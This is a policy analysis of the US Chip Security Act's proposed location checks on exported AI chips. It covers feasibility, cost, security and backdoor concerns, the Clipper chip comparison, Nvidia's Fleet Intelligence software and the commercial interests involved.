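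The SIA and Foster may both be right, because a chip that can answer a ping is only one part of a working system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* says that a small team of generalist software engineers built the H100 prototype in a few weeks, using readily available software. That is good evidence that existing chips can do what the check requires, but much weaker evidence that a worldwide system would catch smugglers who had a government's help. Such a system can fairly be called "untested".

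The trade associations want the technology validated at global scale before the law takes effect. *The Chip Security Act*, a reply to the bill's critics by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a global system without deploying one. That is a good argument against requiring complete proof, but Congress could start with one region or a trial period, which would reveal some of the problems before every exporter had to comply.

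Cost does not seem to be a serious obstacle. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank sceptical of the bill, puts the firmware update at under $1 million and a network of 100 to 500 landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, compared with more than $500 million to design a leading AI chip. These figures leave out the staff who would manage audits and investigate chips that failed to respond, which could cost more than the firmware and servers.

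CSIS also objected to the original bill's 180-day deadline, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. That objection is persuasive for new hardware but not for a firmware update. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers that he did not think the update would be much work. The later versions of the bill extend the deadline to a year.

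CSIS points out that many data centres have little or no internet access, often for security, and that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. An exporter could therefore find that many chips don't respond to pings even though nobody has stolen them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the bill also accepts site audits and statements from American companies that keep secure control of their chips. These alternatives make compliance possible, but the owner of a disconnected data centre would have to accept visits, or Commerce would have to trust a company's statement.

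Critics also argue that a chip's location reveals little about who benefits from it. *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) makes this point about a chip in Singapore, and better timing would not resolve the objection. But smuggling and remote rental are different problems, and Commerce has since issued separate rules on remote access to servers. Nvidia says it supports legislation to give those rules a firmer basis in statute, but it has not publicly given the Chip Security Act the same support.

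### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

Nvidia's best-known security argument is against features that the Chip Security Act would not require. In 2025 the company said it wanted its chips to have "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A backdoor, or hidden way into a device, could let a hacker steal a customer's data, and a kill switch could let a hacker shut down a data centre.

A ping does not let the landmark read the chip's data or stop its work. Nvidia itself distinguished hardware backdoors from software features that the user controls, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites that distinction to support location checks.

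A smuggler could turn off location-checking software, but the chip would then stop reporting, which would itself be a warning sign. A kill switch, however, has to work against the owner's wishes, so it needs much deeper access to the chip.

Nvidia has some reason to worry about what might follow a location check. According to Reuters, Foster's 2025 plan was to track chips and prevent unlicensed ones from booting up. The original bill required Commerce to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. Once every exported chip reported to an outside body, a future Congress might find it easier to require chips to stop working when they fail the check.

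The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but this overstates the text it quotes, which only establishes that the bill does not require one. An explicit ban would reassure buyers more, and supporters of location checks would lose nothing by it if they only want reporting.

Hoefer objects that even reporting creates risks, because attackers could target "call home" features, which could also reveal where sensitive data centres are. The advocacy group replies that modern AI chips can already prove their identity to a remote computer, and that operators already collect data on temperature and power use, which it considers more revealing than approximate location. It estimates a precision of about 50 miles, depending on where the landmarks were.

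This reply is convincing about the chip itself but less so about the records. A spy could learn a lot from the registry of chips, owners and declared sites without accessing any chip. After the Salt Typhoon hacks, whoever runs the location checks should expect attackers to target the database as well as the firmware.

The advocacy group also says that companies would keep the location data and tell the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes the original bill better than the later versions, under which the government could receive much more information. A foreign buyer worried about American surveillance would probably care more about how much the government receives than about the design of the ping.

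### China's questions and foreign buyers

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed this less powerful chip for the Chinese market, and the Trump administration had reversed a restriction on its sale weeks before. The regulator said American experts had claimed that someone could track users through the chips or disable the chips remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors.

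CSIS sees the episode as an early sign of how customers might react to built-in controls. It expects suspicion to spread to governments and companies in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe, and thinks chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could benefit by appearing more neutral. It compares this to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland reconsidering purchases of the American F-35 fighter, partly out of concern that the United States could control the jet through its software.

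China's complaint is poor evidence of how other buyers would react to location checks. The Chinese government wants domestic companies to replace Nvidia, so it has its own reasons to cast doubt on American chips. It also questioned Nvidia when no law required a location check, so rejecting the bill would not necessarily end the accusations. The F-35 comparison involves more relevant buyers, but a country that buys a fighter depends on the United States for its defence in a way that a cloud company buying chips does not. CSIS does not identify a customer that has refused an AI chip over location checks.

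Buyers who wanted to leave Nvidia would also need another supplier. In 2025 Transformer judged that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, remained far behind in both quality and scale. That limits how many customers Nvidia could lose in the short term. Over a decade it could lose more, because distrust of American chips would give other governments a reason to pay for alternatives, even ones that were worse at first.

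Supporters reply that location checks would increase exports. Without the checks, the government has to restrict sales to any country where smuggling is likely, which pushes buyers there towards Chinese suppliers. AI Frontiers suggests that checks could make it easier to sell to "swing states" that are friendly with both Washington and Beijing.

Whether this reply works depends on what the buyer could get before. A company in a restricted country would probably prefer a chip that reports its location to no chip at all, but a company that can already buy the same chip without a check gains nothing from the requirement and may resent it. The supporters' argument would be much stronger if the law promised easier licensing in exchange for verification. The 2025 bill only told Commerce to recommend such changes, so buyers had no guarantee of getting them.

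### The comparison with the Clipper chip

Critics often compare location checks to the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed and the US government introduced in 1993. The chip was meant mainly to encrypt phone calls, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys so that police with legal authority could listen.

Security experts and privacy advocates objected that the keys would be a target for criminals and spies, and that the government might abuse them. The encryption method was also secret, so outside experts could not examine it fully. Few people wanted a security product that the government had a built-in way to bypass, and the government eventually abandoned the plan.

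Clipper was always voluntary for the public. The government promoted it and bought some of the devices, but companies could sell other encryption products and Americans could use them. AI Frontiers says the proposal "mandated a backdoor", which is right about the chip's design but could suggest that everyone had to use it.

| | Clipper chip | Ping-based location check |
|---|---|---|
| What it can reveal | The content of encrypted calls | The chip's approximate location |
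| What the outside body holds | Keys that can decrypt calls | Public keys that can only verify signatures |
| Change to the product | A new piece of hardware | Usually a software or firmware update |
| Can a buyer avoid it? | Yes, by choosing another product | Not on a covered chip, if Commerce requires pings |

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the comparison with the Clipper chip fails because location checks need no new hardware, cannot read a customer's data, and would operate openly under the companies' control. Its point about data is the strongest, because a thief who stole Clipper's keys could have decrypted private calls, but stealing the public keys from a location system would not even let someone impersonate a chip.

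Its point about company control is less convincing. A foreign customer might see little difference between a check run by the American government and one that the government requires an American company to run. The company would also have to report suspicious results to the government.

Clipper is most useful as a warning about how buyers might react. Like Clipper, a chip with location checks would contain a feature that serves the American government rather than the owner, and buyers may object to that even if the feature is technically harmless. According to CSIS, European and Asian firms used Clipper to market alternatives based on privacy and sovereignty, and American companies lost business. CSIS gives no figures for those losses, which would also be hard to separate from the effects of other American policies of the time, such as export limits on strong encryption.

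Clipper was voluntary, whereas location checks would be required by law, so it is hard to predict from Clipper's failure how chips with the checks would sell. Customers could easily reject Clipper because they had other encryption products. A customer who rejects a chip with a location check may have to accept a much less capable one, so the law could last even if customers disliked the checks as much as they disliked Clipper.

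### What Nvidia has done without a mandate

Nvidia's public position on smuggling changed during the debate. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 the company was calling diversion "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

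Nvidia had meanwhile developed a tool that does part of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling. The software assesses location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), so it seems to use a principle similar to the ping.

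Nvidia first tied the software to official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to qualify as partners. Then, on 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds" outside the United States, which are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips. They would use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

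The timing suggests that Nvidia was responding to political pressure. House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours the next day, and the Senate hearing came two days after that. Lawmakers were examining, among other things, whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, had diverted Nvidia's chips to China. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about its business. Huang testified in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

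Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software makes it much harder to argue that location checks are infeasible. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and helps to detect and prevent smuggling. The company would be unlikely to make its customers use a tool that it thought could not work. The SIA's objection could still apply to a system that had to withstand determined attackers everywhere, but it now applies less easily to the basic idea of checking a chip's location.

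Opponents of a law could answer that Nvidia is already solving the problem, and faster than the Commerce Department would. The company can update its software without waiting for a new regulation and focus on the customers it considers risky. Apple introduced its phone lock before any state required one, and that lock appears to have reduced theft.

But a smuggler's customers want the smuggling to succeed, unlike Apple's customers, who wanted a lock that protected them from thieves. Nvidia also earns money on a chip before anyone diverts it, so it bears only part of the harm. Its requirement covers only cloud providers, and Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, which need not be a cloud provider. Nvidia's announcement includes no equivalent promise from rival chip designers, and Nvidia could withdraw its own once the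 pressure eased.

Huang's testimony partly supports the case for government involvement. He wrote that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling" and that industry and government had to work together. He did not mention the Chip Security Act, and working together could mean sharing information rather than accepting a mandate. Still, if Nvidia's tool works, a law could require similar checks from its competitors and from buyers outside its programme, and make it an offence to evade them.

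That would be a better use of a mandate than requiring companies to invent something new. It would also give Commerce early evidence, because BIS could compare Fleet Intelligence's results with physical inspections to find out how often it misses a moved chip or raises a false alarm.

### Who would gain or lose money

Chip companies have a direct interest in opposing the bill because they would pay for compliance, risk losing foreign customers and perhaps lose sales to buyers who intend to smuggle the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Huang denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them. But a seller can profit from diversion without knowing about it, which is a good reason not to leave all the checking to sellers.

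Some of the bill's supporters could profit too. Start-ups that sell location checks would gain a market if Commerce required the checks, and cloud companies could rent out servers as landmarks. CSIS therefore wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to review the options, so that Congress need not rely on "unproven startup claims". Even supporters of the bill have good reason to want this review, because a company's demonstration will rarely include attacks that expose its product's weaknesses.

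Unlike the Macrovision requirement, the bill allows several kinds of mechanism, which reduces this problem. Commerce could still create a similar advantage by accepting only one company's system in practice. Nvidia is an obvious candidate because its Fleet Intelligence software is already in use. If Commerce made that software the standard, smaller chip designers might have to copy or license a rival's system, and Nvidia would be checking on its own customers. An independent body running the landmarks under a published standard would avoid both problems, although it would have its own interest in keeping the requirement.
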